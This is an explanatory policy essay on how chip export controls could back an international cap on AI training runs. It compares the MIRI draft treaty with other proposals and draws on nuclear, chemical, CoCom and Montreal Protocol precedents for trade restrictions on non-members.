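# Chip export controls as a backstop to international limits on AI training runs

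## What a limit on training runs covers, and why non-members matter

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item to a buyer in another country. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and nuclear equipment this way. Since 2022 the United States has also controlled exports of the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to keep a technological lead over China. If a group of states agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, the limit would bind only the states that joined (the members). The members could use export controls to try to extend the limit to non-members, by refusing to supply them with the chips that a large run needs.

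No such agreement existed in early December 2026, but drafts did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it before knowing how to control it. Their draft is therefore strict, and they concede that the political will for it is missing. Its definitions are still useful because a milder agreement would need most of them.

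### Runs, operations and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from huge datasets, and post-training, which is later work on the same model, such as fine-tuning it for a particular task. The definition excludes inference, which is running a finished model to answer questions, because inference doesn't change the parameters.

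The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. AI chips typically calculate with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot reduce the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

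An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the calculations that training and inference require. Scher and colleagues admit that AI chips can't be sharply distinguished from other advanced chips, so their monitoring rules are based on total computing capacity, regardless of how the hardware is labeled. They measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824. Halving the bit length doubles the speed of such a chip, so its TPP stays about the same. Both measures leave out memory, which also affects how well a chip trains models, though Scher and colleagues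 think it matters less than speed.

### Why the limit is on computation

The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Testing the model afterwards is too late, because a dangerous system would already exist and governments would have to police every use of it as well as its creation. A developer can estimate a run's computation before it starts, and the run needs specialised hardware that outsiders can count. A numerical limit also leaves less room for disputes over interpretation. The drafters' precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

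Article IV of the draft sets these levels:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The lower ceiling on post-training deals with models that already exist. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those are free to download. A treaty can't recall them, but it can forbid members to build much further on them, which is why the draft treats any new training of a pre-agreement model as post-training.

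How strict the middle band would be depends on the approval rule, which differs between MIRI's published versions. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The web version, *Article IV*, has the same numerical limits but treats 30 days without a response from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. Both versions allow exceptions, even above 10^24, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

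The ban's threshold is a little below the computation used to train frontier models of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low to leave a buffer, and they call their figures best guesses. Computation is a loose proxy for a model's ability, and it becomes less reliable as developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations.

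### From operations to chips and days

Export controls act on chips, while the cap counts operations. One division connects them:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum, which real runs fall short of because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Scher and colleagues assume that runs use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that chips reach half of that peak in practice. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Each chip then performs about 10^15 useful FLOP/s, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a hundred times as many, about 1.16 million.

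The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A group of 16 would need 11,600 / 16 = 725 days, or about two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 10,000 H100s would need 1.16 million / 10,000 = 116 days, or a little under four months, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

| Size of run | Chip-days | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 116 | 7 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
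| 10^23 FLOP | 1,160 | 72 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 11,600 | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.16 million | 198 years | 3.2 years | 116 days |

These figures are rough. Training times double with 16-bit arithmetic, and large clusters often achieve a smaller share of peak performance than small ones. But the figures are good enough to show that the level of the cap matters a lot. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so a thousand would have cost some $31 million before buildings and networking. Those chips could finish a run at the 10^24 limit in under two weeks, but would need more than three years to reach a cap of 10^26. A strict cap therefore requires much tighter export controls than a loose one, because a leak of chips that would hardly matter under a 10^26 cap would defeat the purpose of a 10^24 cap.

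### The non-member problem

Inside member states, the draft relies on declared data centres, inspectors and approval before a run starts. These measures don't apply in a state that stays out, yet a model trained there can still do harm across borders. Scher and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, which they think would threaten everyone wherever it arose. They also list cyberattacks and biological weapons among the possible misuses of advanced AI. Both can harm people in other countries, so non-members matter even if one doubts the claim about superintelligence.

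A non-member also gains while members limit their own training, because each run it completes helps it catch up with them or extend its lead. It can start from models the members have already released. Post-training one of these at the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP takes about 1,160 H100-days, or less than two weeks on 100 H100s.

Members would notice a training run above the limit in a non-member state, and some would start to ask what their own restraint was achieving. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the technology themselves. Leaders would face the same choice if a non-member ran a project openly, but with less doubt about what it was doing.

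Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They cite a comparison of AI progress by country, but the estimates are their own judgements, not the output of a model. The estimates cover only the time needed to catch up with the leaders. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

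The two figures correspond roughly to two kinds of agreement. One includes both the United States and China, so the non-members start well behind. The other includes the United States and its allies but not China, so the strongest non-member is the runner-up. An effective export control would lengthen either period by leaving non-members with too few chips to catch up in that time.

There may be few non-members. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Their draft agreement also bars supplying chips to states that refuse to join. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a partly encouraging precedent. It has 191 parties, and it has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining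 and North Korea did so after leaving. Whether an agreement on training runs could survive even one such failure depends on how much harm one thinks the failure would do. Scher and colleagues think even a single superintelligence would be unacceptable, so an export control that only delays it must leave enough time for some other measure to work. Someone who expects serious but recoverable harm can place much more value on an export control that some chips get past.

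### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

The United States and China were talking about AI, on a much smaller scale. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that in September they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Later that month President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington. According to both governments' accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed on a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general and implies no shared policy on superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

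The aims for the next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, were similar. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to set up a channel for notifying each other of risks and to compare ways of testing models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump telling the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

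The next day, Bessent announced one substantive result, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns the use of AI systems, and none of these accounts mentions a cap on training.

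The US and China remained rivals over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. An agreement among US allies could build on such rules largely unchanged, but a US–China agreement would have to redirect them at third countries, with help from China, which is now their main target.

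udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce between their countries was to expire on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

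## How draft agreements tie chip supply to membership

Governments that agreed to keep chips from non-members would still have to decide who counts as a member, which goods to withhold and who may grant exceptions. Of the several published proposals that address these questions, the MIRI draft is the most detailed. Its Article VI sets rules for making and selling chips, most of which depend on whether the buyer's country has joined.

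### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues give the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body, an inspectorate that serves all the members. Above it is an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions.

Controls begin at the factory, because a government can refuse an export licence only for a chip it knows about. The technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them, so that inspectors could follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. Monitoring would cover production of the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, then testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they can. A plant that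 closes or switches to other products would remain under monitoring until the technical body had overseen the change.

Scher and colleagues think such monitoring is feasible because the industry is concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three firms dominate HBM, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The main exception is China, which is developing its own supply chain.

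Members may sell or transfer AI chips, and the equipment for making them, only if the technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. How easily a seller gets that authorisation depends on the goods and the buyer:

| Goods | Buyer in a member state | Buyer outside the member states |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
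| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under Article VI | Authorisation and tracking, with no presumption |

A presumption is a default that special circumstances can overturn. The technical body needs a reason to refuse an application when the presumption favours approval, and the applicant needs an unusually good case when it favours denial. The presumption of denial applies to private buyers in non-member states as well as to those states' governments.

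The bottom row of the table covers much more than AI chips. The draft defines an advanced chip as any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which manufacturers have had for more than a decade. This includes phone processors. The rule may be broad because buyers who cannot get AI chips may try to use the closest substitute. But on a literal reading, the technical body would supervise a large part of the electronics trade with non-members, and the draft leaves unclear whether a chip inside a finished phone counts. Scher and colleagues expect their monitoring of AI chip production in factories to have little effect on other products, but that expectation does not cover this export rule.

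The last paragraph of Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit total yearly production of AI chips, while leaving room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The limit is meant to stop a member from building up enough capacity to develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. It would also leave fewer surplus chips for smugglers to divert to non-members, although Scher and colleagues don't make that argument. The United States and China would both have to agree to any limit. The web version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has no production limit.

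The notes to both versions include a harsher option, under which members could ban new AI chips altogether if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Members would then also lose every permitted use of those chips. Under Article VI, a company in a non-member state could still rent chips in a member's data centre, where inspectors would watch for prohibited training, unless members decided to forbid that too.

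### Why chipmaking equipment faces a stricter test

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip typically lasts a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing for many. Suppose one country buys 10,000 AI chips, and another buys the machines for a plant that makes 10,000 a year. If chips last four years, then by year five the first country has none left, while the second has a steady stock of 40,000 and needs no further shipments.

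Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry while it is a member, and then leaves. A member can withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its chipmaking equipment, and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal may fail in practice, and they point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. The strict test therefore comes before the sale, because the other members can no longer refuse to supply a machine once it has crossed the border.

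Under that test, the Executive Council weighs the risk that the receiving state will divert the equipment or withdraw. The rule applies to transfers within a country as well as between countries. An American chipmaker that wanted a Dutch lithography machine would need Beijing's consent. The United States and China could each stop the other from adding capacity, which may make the arrangement tolerable to both. But an unrelated dispute could also hold up replacement machines for years, because a proposal fails if the Council can't reach consensus. The notes to the web version, If Anyone Builds It, give the same reasons for treating equipment strictly, but that version doesn't require consensus for equipment sales.

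### Imports in return for certified rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) would make a state's chip imports depend on how it regulates AI. He imagines an International AI Agency that sets standards for national oversight of the largest training runs and checks whether states meet them. He calls these standards safeguards, after the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that had not passed the agency's checks. Members could reassess a state that later complied.

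Belfield proposes that governments withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth and final phase. They would first give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and log its transfers in a registry. The registry could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Later, governments would add a record of who is responsible for each chip, random audits, and security features on the chips. The existing US-led controls would continue in the meantime, so governments could take the early steps without committing to the treaty.

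Belfield's list of controlled goods is much shorter than MIRI's. He would control state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to produce them, and almost nothing else. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Non-members would avoid most of the disruption to ordinary trade that MIRI's rule could cause, but they would also be freer to assemble computing power from less advanced chips.

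Belfield designed the scheme for a world in which large training runs continue under supervision, so a certified state could import chips and train at the frontier. A training-run agreement could use the same mechanism by having the agency certify that a state enforces the cap. However, one of his supporting arguments would not hold under a fixed cap. He argues that states gain little by stockpiling chips because newer generations soon leave the hoarder unable to compete at the frontier, which is true while the frontier keeps advancing. But the thousand H100s that can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days will be just as fast in five years, if they still work. A non-member that bought chips before the agreement began could therefore break the limit until those chips wore out.

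### Proposals that rely less on refusing chips

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also propose that an international body certify states. They call this jurisdictional certification, because the body would judge a state's system of oversight and not individual companies or AI projects. Participating states would enforce the scheme mainly by refusing goods from an uncertified state if AI played a part in the supply chain, and could also restrict exports of specialised hardware to it. The import restrictions would give members some leverage over a country that makes its own chips, because that country would still lose customers abroad. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because customs officers would have to work out whether AI had contributed to a shipment of, say, car parts.

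*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on computation in every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems. The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit on training, and at 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which the model runs, which Aguirre converts to roughly 100,000 H100s. He expects that a handful of hardware companies could verify compliance. For example, they could build chips that communicate with each other only with permission from an outside authority, or from several authorities acting together. This restriction would still apply to chips in a state that had not signed any agreement.

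In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to deter one another's most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, and do not rely on a training-run agreement. They propose chip licensing and tracking for a separate purpose, to keep high-end chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers denial | What is controlled | What a joining state receives |
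|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, through the Executive Council and technical body | Non-membership; for equipment, also a risk of diversion or withdrawal | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other advanced chips | Monitored AI chips, with approval presumed, and permission to make them |
| Belfield | An international agency certifies; exporting states refuse | Failure to meet the agency's safeguards | Large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, and the equipment for making them | Continued imports of those chips |
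| Trager and colleagues | An international body certifies; each state applies the trade rules | Lack of certification | Goods made with AI and, optionally, hardware for AI | Access to members' markets and hardware |
| Aguirre | Each jurisdiction that hosts AI systems | Computation above the caps | Total computation and its speed | Use of AI chips below the caps |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Individual governments | Risk that a rogue actor gets the chips | High-end AI chips | No membership; lawful buyers get licences |

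### With China or without it

These rules would work very differently in a US–China agreement, where the controls apply to other states, than in an allied agreement without China.

Scher and colleagues assume a US–China agreement and think no other kind would be viable. Belfield considers an agreement among allies more likely. He sees general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage as obstacles to including China. He also sees an advantage in leaving China out, since the existing controls exclude it and could encourage allies to take part. Trager and colleagues' scheme would fit either kind of agreement. Aguirre's caps need neither and could begin as national laws. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes continued rivalry.

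A US–China agreement would reverse American policy on chip exports. Under Article VI, a sale of Nvidia chips to a monitored data centre in China would carry a presumption of approval. The clause governs only the technical body's decision and does not oblige a government to let its companies sell, so Washington could try to keep its own restrictions on China. But access to chips is one of the draft's main incentives to join, and Beijing would have little reason to accept inspectors without it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI.

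An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Belfield says the critical companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the last four kept selling to any buyer, the United States and China would have far less to withhold.

An allied agreement would start with those suppliers and with export rules already in force, but it would face a much stronger non-member in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is only about six months behind, and it could make some of the chips itself. Belfield would let China join and regain access to advanced chips if it gave assurances that others could verify. For this to be a real offer, Washington would have to sell its main rival the best chips as soon as China complied, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that it would.

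The two cases also imply different routes to an agreement. Belfield would extend export controls until they became a treaty. Scher and colleagues outline a path that begins with a joint US–China declaration and limited information sharing. The two governments would then notify each other of large training runs, and later test ways of verifying how chips are used. The full agreement, with its chip controls, would come only at the fourth stage. Until then, Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chip production within a small group of countries, so their route still relies on the kind of controls that China resents.

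### Taiwan

TSMC's plants make Taiwan indispensable to either kind of agreement. But Taiwan could hardly sign one alongside Beijing, which claims the island as part of China. Scher and colleagues propose a solution modeled on nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement and open its plants to inspection.

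That would deal with monitoring but leave a problem with trade. Article VI presumes denial for any buyer outside a member state. If Taiwan counted as outside, members would normally refuse TSMC the machines it needs to make most of the world's AI chips. If Taiwan counted as inside, each new machine would need consensus in the Executive Council, where China would have a veto and Taiwan would have no seat. A workable agreement would need a special rule, perhaps advance approval for replacement machines at existing plants, but the draft has none. The problem would be smaller in an agreement among allies because China would have no veto. Belfield counts Taiwan among the supplier states that already cooperate with the American controls.

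### Governing states that never agreed

Under any of these agreements, the few countries that make the chips would set terms for countries that had no part in writing them. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement arrogant and to say that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, a long-standing criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thinks large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent losing access, and that China could see the scheme as another hostile act.

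Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let a state earn access by its conduct. American controls already affect the whole world market, and he expects them to last because both US parties support them. He makes this argument most strongly for China, saying that the 2024 controls cut off all its access to advanced chips. That overstates the situation in late 2026, when China still had some access for the Commerce Department to restrict. The comparison with current controls is also less reassuring for a state that can already buy the chips it wants, because certification would be a new burden.

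The reply weakens further if the supplier states keep training frontier models themselves. Belfield also explores a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs. If those governments also largely decided who could import chips, outsiders would suspect them of protecting their lead. The MIRI draft is more even-handed here because its limit of 10^24 FLOP also applies to the United States and China.

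The draft by Scher and colleagues is less even-handed about who makes the rules. The Executive Council can amend the agreement, while other members can only recommend changes. A country that joined would be accepting rules that two governments could later rewrite, and if it left in protest, it would lose its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can act faster and reflects where power over AI lies, and they allow for it to grow. The web version, If Anyone Builds It, gives every member a vote in a conference that sets overall policy. Its Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions need only a majority, so either the United States or China could be outvoted, and each might refuse to join on those terms.

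None of this gives non-members a say. Refusing to sell them chips is fairly easy to defend, because each supplier is deciding about its own trade. But Article I of the MIRI draft would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, including chips a non-member had made for itself. Scher and colleagues could answer that a country that builds superintelligence also imposes something on others without their consent. That is a serious answer if they are right about the danger. But a government that expects only lesser harms from AI could accept the case for withholding chips and still reject any claim over the chips its neighbours make.

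## Earlier treaties that restricted trade with non-members

Governments have often withheld goods from countries outside an agreement, either to keep the goods from those who might misuse them or to press those countries to join. Nuclear controls and Cold War technology controls served mainly the first purpose, while the ozone treaty's trade restrictions served mainly the second. Chip controls could serve either purpose.

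### Nuclear suppliers and the exemption for India

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts what members may sell to any state that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power. They may supply nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to process or produce it, only if the material comes under IAEA safeguards. This condition applies to the goods, whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty. A country that never signed could therefore buy a reactor, admit inspectors to it, and build weapons at other, uninspected sites.

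In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. The group has no founding treaty, so its members decide by consensus and each applies the guidelines through its own law. Because the group was informal, France, a major exporter, could take part long before it joined the treaty in 1992.

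The early guidelines did not cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the 1980s Iraq, a treaty member, bought machine tools and other dual-use goods from Western companies for a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992 the suppliers added controls on these goods. They also agreed to sell reactors and other major nuclear items only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This condition came close to a membership test, because the treaty requires the same safeguards of every member without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel did not meet the condition.

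In September 2008 the group, then 45 members, exempted India at the urging of the United States. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. In return for the exemption, it promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary pause on nuclear tests. Defenders could point out that inspectors gained access to more reactors. Critics replied that other countries had given up nuclear weapons partly to get this trade, and India now had it on easier terms. India was a large potential customer and a useful partner against China, and the suppliers gave way 34 years after its first test. China, a member since 2004, later built more reactors for Pakistan and argued that an older contract covered them.

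The group now has 48 members, but some of the worst leaks bypassed it. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and his network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member. Western governments broke up the network in 2003 and 2004.

### Chemicals with different amounts of civilian use

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are the most important states outside it. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, and the limits on exports to non-members become looser as ordinary industrial use grows:

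| Schedule | Example | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in large amounts to make plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use and no resale abroad |

Members also may not import Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members, so a non-member's chemical companies lose customers as well as suppliers. American chemical manufacturers lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, warning that staying out would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Others also urged approval, but this is one of the clearest cases of a trade rule leading an industry to lobby for joining a treaty.

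The limits had much less effect on Syria, which stayed outside the convention until 2013 and built up a chemical stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Some of its supply predated the convention. The British government later admitted that British companies had probably sold Syria ingredients for nerve agents in the 1980s. Syria joined after the United States threatened air strikes in response to a sarin attack near Damascus. A government that badly wants something a treaty bans may accept lost trade for decades.

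### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The United States and its European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon from China too. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Like the nuclear suppliers, they had no treaty. They met in Paris and agreed lists of controlled goods unanimously, and each government then issued or refused its own licences. CoCom's targets could not gain access by joining, which makes it the closest precedent for an agreement among US allies that simply keeps chips from China.

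CoCom's best-known failure began in 1981, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler, exempt model. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which could use them to shape submarine propellers.

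An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. The affair became public only in 1987. A Japanese court fined the company 2 million yen, well under $20,000, and gave two of its managers suspended sentences. The US Congress responded much more harshly, and in 1988 it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to hear. Other analysts pointed out that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the damage is still in dispute.

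The case shows how much a licensing system depends on the weakest check in any member state. Toshiba Machine needed only to give one false description to one ministry that did not look closely. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet collapse. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, none of which can veto another's exports.

### The Montreal Protocol

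The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to it. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries outside the treaty and sell from there. *Article 4*, in the current text published by the United Nations Environment Programme, therefore restricts trade in both directions. Members had to stop importing the original group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. They must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not subsidise exports of plants or equipment that would help a non-member produce them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or making substitutes is exempt.

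Members also agreed to list finished products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of them from non-members. They considered extending the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Experts found that unworkable, and the members never adopted it. The import restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose could also prove unworkable.

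Two paragraphs near the end of Article 4 would be useful in an agreement on chips. The first lets members keep trading with a state that has not signed if they find that it fully complies and it reports its data. The second treats a member that rejects the limits on a particular chemical as a non-member for that chemical. Both make trade depend on what a state does, whereas the MIRI draft's presumption of denial depends on membership alone. Under that draft, a country that obeyed the cap but objected to being governed by Washington and Beijing would still lose access to chip imports.

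The original 1987 treaty was less strict about exports. UNEP's *Article 4* in its original form banned only the treaty's developing-country members from exporting to non-members. Industrialised members could keep exporting, but those exports would eventually count against their own limits. The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Under the original text, as printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), a member would no longer be able to subtract exports to non-members from 1993, so every tonne it sold them would use up a tonne of its allowance. In 1990 the members replaced this rule with a general export ban. The accounting rule could still suit chips if members limited their own production, as the MIRI draft would permit. Each chip a member sold to a non-member would then be one it could not use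 at home, which would give its own industry a reason to object.

### Why a trade ban can make joining pay

A country that cuts pollution pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit, so each would prefer that the others do the work. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to the way its trade ban changed this incentive.

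Suppose that joining the treaty costs a state 3 units, and that a state that stays out loses its trade with each member, worth 0.5 units per member. The state benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect its decision. If m states already belong, joining secures trade worth 0.5m. The state is therefore better off joining when 0.5m > 3, that is, when there are more than six members.

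| States already in | Trade regained by joining | Cost of joining | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With fewer than seven members, countries outside the treaty don't want to join and those inside would rather leave. Once there are seven, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, until every country has joined. Zero membership and full membership are both stable, so much depends on how the agreement starts. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it, so no state risked being bound almost alone.

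The example leaves out the members' own loss of trade with outsiders. Lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) set out a later model of Barrett's that includes this loss. With the same numbers and 20 states in all, a state that joins m members regains 0.5m but loses 0.5 for each of the 19 − m states still outside. The state then gains from joining only if 0.5m − 0.5(19 − m) > 3, which requires 13 members instead of seven.

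Outsiders may also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that if outsiders can retaliate, the threat of lost trade never guarantees full membership. Depending on the model's parameters, either no state has a reason to join or each joins only if it expects enough others to. They also tested the idea in a laboratory game with volunteers playing for payoffs. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to cooperation, while in the other the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point. Players tried the link more often in the single-vote version, but it also failed more often, and they did better overall when the link needed enough votes. Laboratory volunteers are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the result fits the way the Montreal Protocol's negotiators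 set its entry condition.

Barrett adds that a trade threat must be both severe and believable, but severity makes a threat less believable because a severe ban usually hurts the countries that impose it. He thinks Montreal's threat was believable because members would gain from a ban that stopped production from moving to non-members and undoing their own cuts. Members of a training-run agreement would have a similar reason to refuse to sell chips to non-members, since those chips could be used to train the models members had agreed not to build. Whether they acted on it would depend on how they weighed that danger against lost sales.

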